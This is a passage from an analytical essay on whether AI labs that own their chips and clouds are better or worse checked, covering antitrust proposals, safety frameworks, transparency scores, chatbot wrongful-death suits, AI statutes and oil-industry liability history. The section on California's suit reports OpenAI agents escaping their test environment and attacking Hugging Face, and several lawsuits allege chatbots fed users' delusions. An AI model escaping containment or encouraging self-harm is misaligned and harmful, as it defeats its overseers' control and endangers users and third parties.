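Anthropic fears that the cloud providers may put other customers first, including "competitors in which they have invested". It also warns that the providers may learn things that help them compete with Claude. Lichtenberg quotes Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships when she ran the agency, as saying that the providers' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

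These conflicts make a cloud company a poorer check on other companies' models. If Google withdrew Anthropic's TPUs because it believed the next Claude was dangerous, Anthropic could reply that Google only wanted the chips for Gemini, and outsiders could not easily tell who was right. A cloud company that trained no models could refuse service more credibly. Labs would also be more willing to let it inspect their work, whereas Anthropic has good commercial reasons not to show Google code and test results that could help it improve Gemini.

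Google's shares in Anthropic create the opposite incentive. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would lose rent and reduce the value of its investment. Google therefore has one financial reason to refuse Anthropic too quickly and another to refuse too slowly, and neither depends on whether Claude is safe. Integration removes an outside check on Gemini and makes the check Google could have provided on Claude less reliable.

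### Breaking the companies up

Some competition lawyers want to ban companies from operating at several stages of the AI supply chain, a remedy called structural separation. American law has long kept banks out of ordinary commerce for fear that they would use their control over money to favour businesses they owned. A similar rule could stop cloud companies from training frontier models.

Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the AI industry is concentrated both within stages, such as cloud computing, and across them, and that governments should make market structure part of AI regulation. Their earlier *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that such concentration can raise prices, slow innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

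Which businesses to separate is open to debate. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several options. Governments could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (the general-purpose models that other products build on), make large technology companies sell their clouds, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. The first would force Google to choose between its cloud and Gemini. The last would affect Nvidia and perhaps also Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic, since both companies design chips too.

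Safety benefits most from separating the cloud business from the AI lab. A cloud company can monitor a training run and stop it, while a chip designer loses most of its influence once it has sold the chips. Separating Google's chip design business from its cloud business would therefore add little independent oversight.

Separating the cloud from the lab would restore an independent check, but it would also restore the intermediary excuse. An independent Google Cloud could refuse to train the next Gemini, but if it agreed and the model later shut down a hospital, it could tell the patients' families that it had only rented out the servers. The experiments on delegation suggest that many people would accept this. The company might use the excuse far more often than the check, because Gemini's developer would probably be its largest customer and few suppliers turn away their largest customer.

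Some proposals would weaken the check in another way. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* recommends making the dominant companies sell their clouds and then regulating those clouds like electricity or railways, with audits, stress tests and fair access for every customer. An electricity company can't cut off a factory for making something the company dislikes. If the law required cloud companies to serve everyone, they would lose the power to refuse service, which made them useful as a check. A regulator could avoid this by allowing refusals on published safety grounds that applied equally to every customer.

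Governments could also leave Google intact and require it to show Gemini's test results to an outside body with the power to stop a release. That would provide a check without giving Google an excuse, because Google would still make all the decisions it makes now and would have to defend them. It would also address the larger weakness in the calculation, that suppliers couldn't see the tests. But the outside body would have to understand the tests and withstand Google's lobbying. Supporters of structural separation also have reasons unrelated to safety. The American Prospect describes it as a remedy for the conflicts of interest that arise when one company plays several roles in a market, and an outside safety body wouldn't remove those conflicts.

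### What Google has published about its own models

An integrated company has no separate supplier to check it, so outsiders depend heavily on what it chooses to publish. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limitations and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the American government and at international meetings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

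Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". The next day, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Google published a card on 16 April and added a mention of external testers on 28 April, without giving details. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) put off a detailed technical report until the 2.5 models were generally available.

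Google controlled both the model's release and its model card, so no other company could delay the release until the card was ready. A separate cloud company could have refused to offer the model until then, but there is no particular reason to think it would have, since cloud companies want popular new models as early as possible.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It has sections on independent outside testing of whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it also covers the risk of losing control of the model. Google did not find that its models had significantly accelerated AI research overall, although they were beginning to automate parts of the work.

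The Argon report is much better than a late model card, but Google still decided which outsiders to involve and what to publish. The Future of Life Institute, reviewing evidence from before the Argon report, warned that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both paid outside testers, which limited the testers' independence. The testers also cannot stop a release if they dislike what they find.

### Promises in safety frameworks

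Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each published a framework describing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version since May 2024. Google DeepMind says it brings in external parties "where required or appropriate", so Google decides whether to involve them when the law doesn't require it.

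Amazon and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025. Both cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with cyberattacks. Amazon's also covers automated AI research, and Microsoft's also covers advanced autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself. Amazon could act as an independent check if it came to think that Claude was too dangerous to host. But it wrote its framework for models it develops, such as Nova, so we can learn little from it about what Amazon would do in that situation.

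A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and now says only that it would consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. Anthropic's suppliers evidently didn't prevent its retreat, though several could have made future computing contracts conditional on the original promise.

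### Comparing the grades

If outside suppliers made developers more careful, labs that rent their computing might get better safety grades than integrated developers. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

| Developer | Designs AI chips and runs a public cloud | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 |
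| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 |

With only two integrated companies on the list, differences in score between them and the others could easily be accidental. Anthropic and OpenAI both score higher than Google, which seems to favour independent labs, but the two integrated companies average 1.44 and the other seven average 1.23, which seems to favour integration. Anthropic's founders also cared a great deal about safety before they had any suppliers, which may explain its score better than who owns its servers.

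The grades also partly measure openness, because the experts relied mainly on what companies had made public. Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures openness directly. It scored 13 developers on 100 questions about matters such as training data, computing, safety tests and use. The average score was about 41. Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were all in a middle group that averaged 36. Since the previous year, Amazon's score had fallen by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6 and OpenAI's by 14.

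The questions the companies answered follow a faint pattern. Amazon's disclosures closely resembled Google's, and Anthropic's resembled OpenAI's, but neither pair was clearly more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, Amazon and OpenAI no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Stanford HAI adds that none of the four companies disclosed how much energy or water it used to build its model. Google didn't publish these figures even though it runs the data centres itself, whereas a lab could say that its cloud provider has them.

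IBM scored highest, with 95 points. It also designs chips and runs a cloud, though its models are not at the frontier. It sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that companies with such customers were consistently more open. They also found that developers who wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. Google, Amazon and OpenAI wrote their own, while the Stanford team compiled Anthropic's from public documents, so Anthropic may have lost points for not taking part.

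Following one company as it became integrated would be more informative. Microsoft is the obvious candidate, since it has moved from relying on OpenAI's models to training its own, but it isn't in the latest edition of either index.

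## How courts and statutes treat integrated firms and their partners

Google decides what to publish about Gemini's safety, but a court can order it to hand over unpublished safety information and to pay for any harm it is liable for. Bereaved families have sued Google as the supplier and backer of a start-up, Microsoft as OpenAI's partner, and Google as the developer of Gemini. In each role, the company has a different argument about how closely it was connected to the death.

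### Google as a supplier and backer

Character.AI runs an app in which users chat with invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all her claims proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so Conway made no findings about what Google had done.

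In Garcia's account, the founders of Character.AI had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start Character.AI, and in May 2023 Google's cloud began supplying the new company with chips, including TPUs, in return for a loan that could convert into shares. In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death, Google licensed Character.AI's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

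Garcia's claims included negligence, selling a defective product, failing to warn users, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to helping it do wrong. This is a legal version of the intermediary excuse, and Garcia had two theories against it.

Garcia's first theory was that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Conway held that Google had not supplied a component merely because Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to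 the app's design, and that the app would not have existed without Google's chips. Conway thought this could amount to substantial participation. She contrasted it with an earlier case in which the court found that designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough.

The chips were the weaker part of Garcia's theory of Google's liability. Character.AI may have needed Google's TPUs, but it also needed ASML's lithography machines, and that would be a poor reason to sue ASML over a chatbot. Her allegation that the underlying model was first built at Google would have connected Google much more closely to the defect, if she had been able to prove it.

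Garcia's second theory was that Google aided and abetted Character.AI. She had to show that Character.AI did wrong, that Google knew about it, and that Google gave it substantial assistance. This resembles Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, except that they also blame a helper who should have known. Florida law requires actual knowledge, so even recklessness is not enough. Conway found the allegation of knowledge plausible because Google's employees had studied LaMDA's dangers to users.

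A company does not legally assist a wrong by providing only routine services. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist group whose members used the site like everyone else. Judge Conway distinguished Google's services because Garcia alleged that only sophisticated customers could get them and that Google had tailored them to Character.AI's needs.

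Conway therefore relied on specificity and knowledge, two of the components of causal distance. If other courts follow this reasoning, a cloud company will face less legal risk renting out standard servers than adapting its services to one lab. Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic are plainly not standard. But neither company built an early version of Claude and decided that it was too dangerous to release, so it would be much harder to show that they knew of a defect.

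Even the evidence about LaMDA might not have been enough at trial. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that Conway could not consider what Google or Character.AI had done to fix the problem after 2021. If Google believed the problem had been fixed, it did not know that the app was defective.

Google rejected the whole account. Its spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed any component of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google also denied having an ownership stake in Character.AI, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*.

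No jury weighed these arguments. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Conway's order remains useful to other plaintiffs, but it shows only that a cloud company that invests in a partner can face a trial for harm done by that partner's model, not that it would lose.

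In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and began trying to sell its business. Its chief executive partly blamed legal troubles, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Anyone with an unsettled claim against the company would have to compete with its other creditors. Plaintiffs try to reach a start-up's backers partly because a backer such as Google can still pay.

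### Microsoft as a partner

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which, according to a later lawsuit, confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Adams had never used ChatGPT. Courthouse News Service's *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* reports that a bank acting as her executor sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and some of OpenAI's employees and investors in a California state court that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the suit as the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft, and the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

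In addition to citing Microsoft's business relationship with OpenAI, the estate alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT, knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short. The allegation is plausible because the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's models before release. But the estate would have to prove that Microsoft reviewed this release, that it knew about the tests, and that OpenAI needed or at least relied on its approval.

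Proving this would put Microsoft in a much worse position than an ordinary cloud provider. In June 2026 the mother of another ChatGPT user who had died sued OpenAI, and her complaint, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), describes OpenAI's operations as "powered by Microsoft Corporation". A company that only powers a lab can still argue that the lab chose what to release, but it can't argue this about a release it approved.

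Microsoft could argue that OpenAI trained and released the model, that Microsoft could not have stopped OpenAI on its own, and that Soelberg's own act came between the release and the death. The last argument is weaker here than in most killings. On Hart and Honoré's account, only a free and informed act breaks the causal chain, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT helped convince Soelberg that his mother was a threat to his life. If so, he was badly misinformed, partly because of the model.

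In April 2026, while the state case was still pending, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a separate suit by Soelberg's own estate against OpenAI companies and Altman. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Seeborg explained that the two cases could come out differently because a duty to warn depends on which risk the defendants knew about. They might have known that ChatGPT could endanger its users without knowing that it could endanger their families.

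### Google as the developer

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had killed himself the previous October, sued Google in a federal court in California. He alleged that Gemini had drawn his son into a delusion and encouraged him to die. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its models had invented crimes and attributed them to him. Google answered that many of his claims concerned errors in an older chatbot, and that a creative user can get any chatbot to produce something misleading. The allegations in both cases are unproven.

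Google could not tell either court that a separate company had trained or released the model. Its arguments concern the user and the safeguards, and any developer could make them. OpenAI similarly argues, in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

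Plaintiffs have less to prove against an integrated firm. Gavalas's father doesn't have to show that Google knew of another company's wrongdoing or gave it substantial help. He still has to show that Gemini was defective or that Google was careless, and that this caused the death. These are the hardest things to prove in most chatbot cases, and they are no easier or harder to prove if Gemini ran on Google's chips rather than Nvidia's.

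### California against OpenAI

A state can sue over a danger before anyone has died. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company it controls, OpenAI Group. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

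Bonta treats the attack as something OpenAI did. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment. Legal precedent gives him some support. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A developer that knows its agents behave unpredictably therefore can't escape liability because it didn't expect a particular action. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Courts may be stricter on this point than the receivers in the Zurich experiment, who punished dictators less when a die had made the choice.

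Bonta named no cloud or chip company as a defendant, but he named the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In Carrier's complaint, the reason for suing the Foundation is that it governs the whole organisation and is responsible for its safety mission. Microsoft, which has a large stake in the for-profit company but does not control it, is not a named defendant. Bonta's choice therefore follows control rather than investment. In a similar case over Gemini, Google would be the developer, the cloud company and the management that controls both.

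Bonta's legal theories are much older than AI. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, a condition that interferes with rights the whole community shares. A court can order a company to remove a nuisance without waiting for a victim to prove a loss. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta complains that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This resembles the complaint about the brick thrown off a building. In early December 2026, the case was less than three weeks old and no court had tested its allegations.

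### Whom the statutes regulate

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. A provider must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

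Selling chips or renting out servers does not make a company a provider. But the Act requires businesses that supply components or services for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to agree in writing to give their customers the information and technical help they need. This requirement could cover some cloud services, but it does not oblige suppliers to check what their customers are doing.

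Companies that adapt a model are harder to classify under the Act. Reed and colleagues object to its use of "deployer" for the business that finally uses a system, and would reserve the word for whoever modifies the model before it reaches that business. If Microsoft builds a product on an OpenAI model, it becomes the provider of that product, while OpenAI usually remains the provider of the model. European Commission guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

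California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. "Large" developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, disclose how far outsiders took part in those assessments, and report regularly to the state on the risks of using models internally.

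The law classifies a developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Suppose two labs each earn $50 million a year, but one belongs to a hyperscaler and the other rents a hyperscaler's servers. Only the first is a large developer, although both may train equally dangerous models. In this respect, the law does require more of an integrated company.

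An investment without control does not have this effect. Amazon's non-voting shares probably don't make it an affiliate of Anthropic, though Anthropic earns far more than $500 million on its own.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version drops that ban and largely follows California's law, including the $500 million threshold. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

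| | Google, for Gemini | Amazon, for Nova | Amazon, for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A provider's duties, including those for systemic risk | A provider's duties; those for systemic risk only if Nova meets the test | No provider's duties; Anthropic has them |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's duties | The same, if training Nova took more than 10²⁶ calculations | None for supplying chips and servers; Anthropic has the developer's duties |
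| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A large developer's duties | The same, if Nova is above the computing threshold | None for supplying chips and servers; Anthropic has the developer's duties |

All three laws attach duties to training and releasing a model, as Hart and Honoré's account would suggest. Designing TPUs gives Google no additional duties, and Anthropic's use of Trainium gives Amazon hardly any. But European fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual revenue. If the Commission counted the whole company's revenue, a developer that also earned money from search, advertising and cloud computing could owe far more than a lab that only sold models. The maximum would be $12 billion on revenue of $400 billion, and $300 million on revenue of $10 billion. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation, a small amount for either company.

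SB 1047, a Californian bill that preceded SB 53, would have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines. This was much like the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 left out the duties on cloud companies. Amazon's lack of legal duties for Claude therefore reflects a political choice and doesn't show that Amazon has no moral responsibility.

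### Where legal and moral responsibility come apart

The requirement of actual knowledge in *Garcia* leaves out one of the most common ways a partner can be at fault. An investor that never asks about a lab's safety tests may be to blame for its ignorance, but under Florida's rule on aiding and abetting, that ignorance could be a complete defence. Courts require actual knowledge because banks and cloud companies would otherwise have to investigate every customer. But the rule rewards partners for not asking questions, while the OECD recommends that they ask them.

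Even a partner that did know may never have to admit it. The evidence is usually in its internal messages, which plaintiffs can demand only after a judge lets the case proceed, and settlements often keep those messages private. Google and Character.AI settled before a trial could show what Google had known, so the moral question about Google's part in Sewell's death is as unresolved as it was in 2025.

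Courts presume that a company and its owners are separate. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so owning part of a lab is not enough to make an investor pay. Garcia withdrew her claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. She tried to overcome the presumption for Character.AI's founders by alleging that they were indistinguishable from their company and had created it to get round Google's safety rules. Conway allowed her to look for evidence that the Florida court had jurisdiction over them.

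Some limits on liability exist because legislators and judges worry about its effects. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that liability without fault could leave society worse off by discouraging AI systems that do more good than harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that companies would hesitate to use agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. These may be good reasons not to make a company pay, but they don't show that it is blameless. In *Garcia* the defendants also argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. Conway declined to accept this at such an early stage. If higher courts accept the argument, it could shield careless developers as well as careful ones.

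Private claims also depend on someone being hurt. If Google released a model recklessly and no one was hurt, no family could sue it, and only a public official such as Bonta could act. Private citizens can't enforce SB 53 or the RAISE Act either.

Integration makes some cases easier to bring. Suppose the families of the two patients who died in the hospital sue. If the agent ran on Gemini, they can ask one company for the chip orders, the test results and the record of who approved the release, and they don't need to prove what one company knew about another. If a separate lab trained the model on rented servers, their claim against the lab is just as straightforward, and only the claim against the cloud company requires proof of knowledge and substantial help.

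So the advantage depends largely on whether the lab can pay. A family suing Anthropic would gain little money by adding Amazon as a defendant, because Anthropic has ample cash, but a family suing a start-up like Character.AI might recover very little unless it could also hold the backer liable.

Plaintiffs can benefit when a lab and its cloud provider are separate companies, because each may try to escape liability by blaming the other and produce emails it would not otherwise have volunteered. At Google, which does both, the departments share lawyers and have no reason to testify against one another.

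## What happened in other industries when firms merged or split hazardous work

A start-up that can't afford to compensate victims has less reason to protect them. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Chemical and oil companies have merged and split hazardous work for decades, and economists have studied whether they do it to avoid paying for accidents and whether it makes the work more dangerous.

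### Why a poor company takes too little care

A company with $30,000 loses the same amount whether it does $30,000 of harm or $100,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company that could do more harm than it can pay for tends to spend too little on safety and to take up activities that aren't worth their risk. In one of its examples, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only its $100 million. These companies also have little reason to insure themselves. If the company with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

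A rich company can take advantage of this by paying a poor one to do its dangerous work. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, gives a numerical example. Suppose a job brings in $100 million if all goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which would do $1,000 million of harm. Basic precautions cost $2 million and leave a 2 per cent chance of an accident, while thorough ones cost $10 million and halve that chance. The rich company could pay for all the harm, but a small contractor has only $500 million. On average, in millions of dollars, they can expect:

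| Who does the work | Precautions | Income from the job | Cost of precautions | Compensation paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company | Basic | 98 | 2 | 20 | 76 |
| Rich company | Thorough | 99 | 10 | 10 | 79 |
| Small contractor | Basic | 98 | 2 | 10 | 86 |
| Small contractor | Thorough | 99 | 10 | 5 | 84 |

The rich company would choose thorough precautions and the contractor basic ones. If the contractor does the work, the two companies have $7 million more profit to share, but an accident is twice as likely. The victims can also expect to receive $10 million less compensation than they are owed, so they lose more than the companies gain.

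Contracting out becomes less attractive if a court might make the rich company pay whatever damages the contractor can't. The rich company would then prefer a thorough contractor, but in Brooks's example it can't see what precautions the contractor takes and can't profitably pay it enough to be thorough. Contracting out is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay is below 70 per cent, or about 57 per cent if an accident would do $2 billion of harm. Tougher liability can thus lead a company either to contract out dangerous work or to keep it, depending on how easily courts can make the company pay for harm the contractor causes.

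### Small firms in dangerous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that large companies were shedding dangerous work. They concentrated on hazards that cause disease many years later, because a small employer may have closed before its workers fall ill. They found that more small firms than usual entered hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules were becoming stricter. Brooks quotes their estimate that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole American economy by roughly 20 per cent.

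That effect is very large, but the evidence about its cause is indirect. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that the study does not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Some small firms may also have entered because liability had raised their bigger rivals' costs. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which used differences between American states' pollution laws, found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily grown in number. It also found that holding polluters liable even when they were not at fault made toxic releases rarer and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the laws and the releases influencing each other.

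A company can also hand over responsibility for safety while keeping the work on its own site. Brooks describes research by James Rebitzer on petrochemical plants, where liability rules for employers encouraged large companies to have contractors train and supervise some of the workers, even though the large companies were often better able to do so themselves. A cloud company that avoided looking at a lab's safety tests for fear of becoming liable would be making a similar choice.

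### Oil companies and their tankers

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the limits on shipowners' liability and let states set their own rules. Most coastal states set no limit on liability. Industry groups warned that the big oil companies would stop carrying their own oil and leave it to small operators with old ships and few assets. President George H. W. Bush expressed a similar worry when he signed the Act.

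Brooks tested this prediction with the reports that ship operators file with the US Army Corps of Engineers. In 1989 about 20 of the largest oil companies carried 28.8 per cent of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States. Their share rose to 62.2 per cent in 1990 and then to about two-thirds. In Britain, where the law had not changed in this way, the big companies' shipments rose by 12 per cent in 1990 and fell back the next year.

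Brooks concludes that the companies had more to lose from a careless contractor than they could gain by using one to escape liability. Courts might make them pay anyway, and customers might blame whoever owned the oil. The timing leaves some doubt, though. Congress passed the Act in August 1990, but the big companies' share of the American tanker fleet hardly changed until 1993, when it jumped. The companies could have chartered the extra ships, but a change in how operators reported their voyages might also explain the jump.

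Some American states make the owner of the oil liable for a spill as well as the owner of the ship. Wood, in *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, found that tankers belonging to the big oil companies were more likely than other tankers to call at ports in those states. We would expect this if companies carry their own oil when hiring someone else no longer protects them from liability.

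Shipping also became safer. Tankers and barges spilled between 2 and 7 million gallons a year in American waters from 1980 to 1988, but less than 1.4 million a year from 1991 to 1996. Integration may have helped, but oil companies also began inspecting chartered ships more strictly, and the Act required new tankers to have double hulls.

Many oil companies moved their shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unfamiliar names. Exxon's became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied trying to avoid liability. A subsidiary can let a company control dangerous work without putting all its own assets at risk.

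### Pollution by subsidiaries after Bestfoods

A parent company, like any other shareholder, doesn't normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent has to pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic site only if it abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example to commit fraud, or ran the polluting plant itself. Choosing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are not enough. The Court rejected the tests of some appeals courts, which had made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to.

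The ruling gave parent companies more protection in the regions with broad rules and changed little elsewhere, so Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, could compare how pollution changed in the two groups of regions. They used reports that plants made to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1994 and 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants in different regions that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

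In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased the toxic waste they released into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15 to 17 per cent. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries in poor financial health, as Shavell's theory predicts. Investors seem to have noticed the advantage, since shares of the most exposed parents gained about 1 per cent around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

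This is better evidence than the other studies offer, because a change in the law affected some plants and not other, similar ones. The plants reported their own emissions, but misreporting would distort the result only if it changed differently in the two groups of regions. The effect was fairly small. Most plants did not start dumping waste as soon as their parent companies were protected, perhaps because other environmental laws still applied to the plants.

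An integrated AI company could use the same protection. Google could move Gemini's development into a subsidiary with little money of its own, while Google's senior managers still chose the subsidiary's directors and approved its budget. Under a rule like *Bestfoods*, Google would take a legal risk if those managers ran the subsidiary's safety tests, even if they were the people best able to prevent an accident. Integrating chips, cloud and model doesn't put more wealth behind a promise to pay if the company then splits them into separate legal entities.

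### Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

Exxon owned the oil in the Exxon Valdez, and its shipping subsidiary owned the tanker and employed the crew. Brooks notes that Exxon was held criminally responsible for its subsidiary's conduct, partly because the government treated drilling, refining and shipping as parts of one enterprise. Nobody had to work out which of several oil companies should pay for the disaster. Sebok (2008) puts the cost of Exxon's clean-up at $2.1 billion, and Grist puts its total spending on the disaster by 2008 at $3.4 billion.

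But Exxon spent years contesting how much it owed. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and an appeals court later halved the sum. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Overturns $2.5B in Exxon Punitives, Sets 1-1 Ratio* reports that the Supreme Court limited the punitive damages to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensatory damages. That came to about $15,500 for each of the 32,677 claimants, 19 years after the spill. The justices also split evenly on whether maritime law lets a court punish a company for its agents' acts, so an integrated company with no contractor to blame can still argue that it shouldn't be punished for what its captain did.

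The Deepwater Horizon disaster involved three main companies. BP owned most of the well in the Gulf of Mexico, Transocean owned the drilling rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. In April 2010 the rig exploded, killing 11 people, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) conclude that all three companies had safety failings, which together almost certainly made the spill possible.

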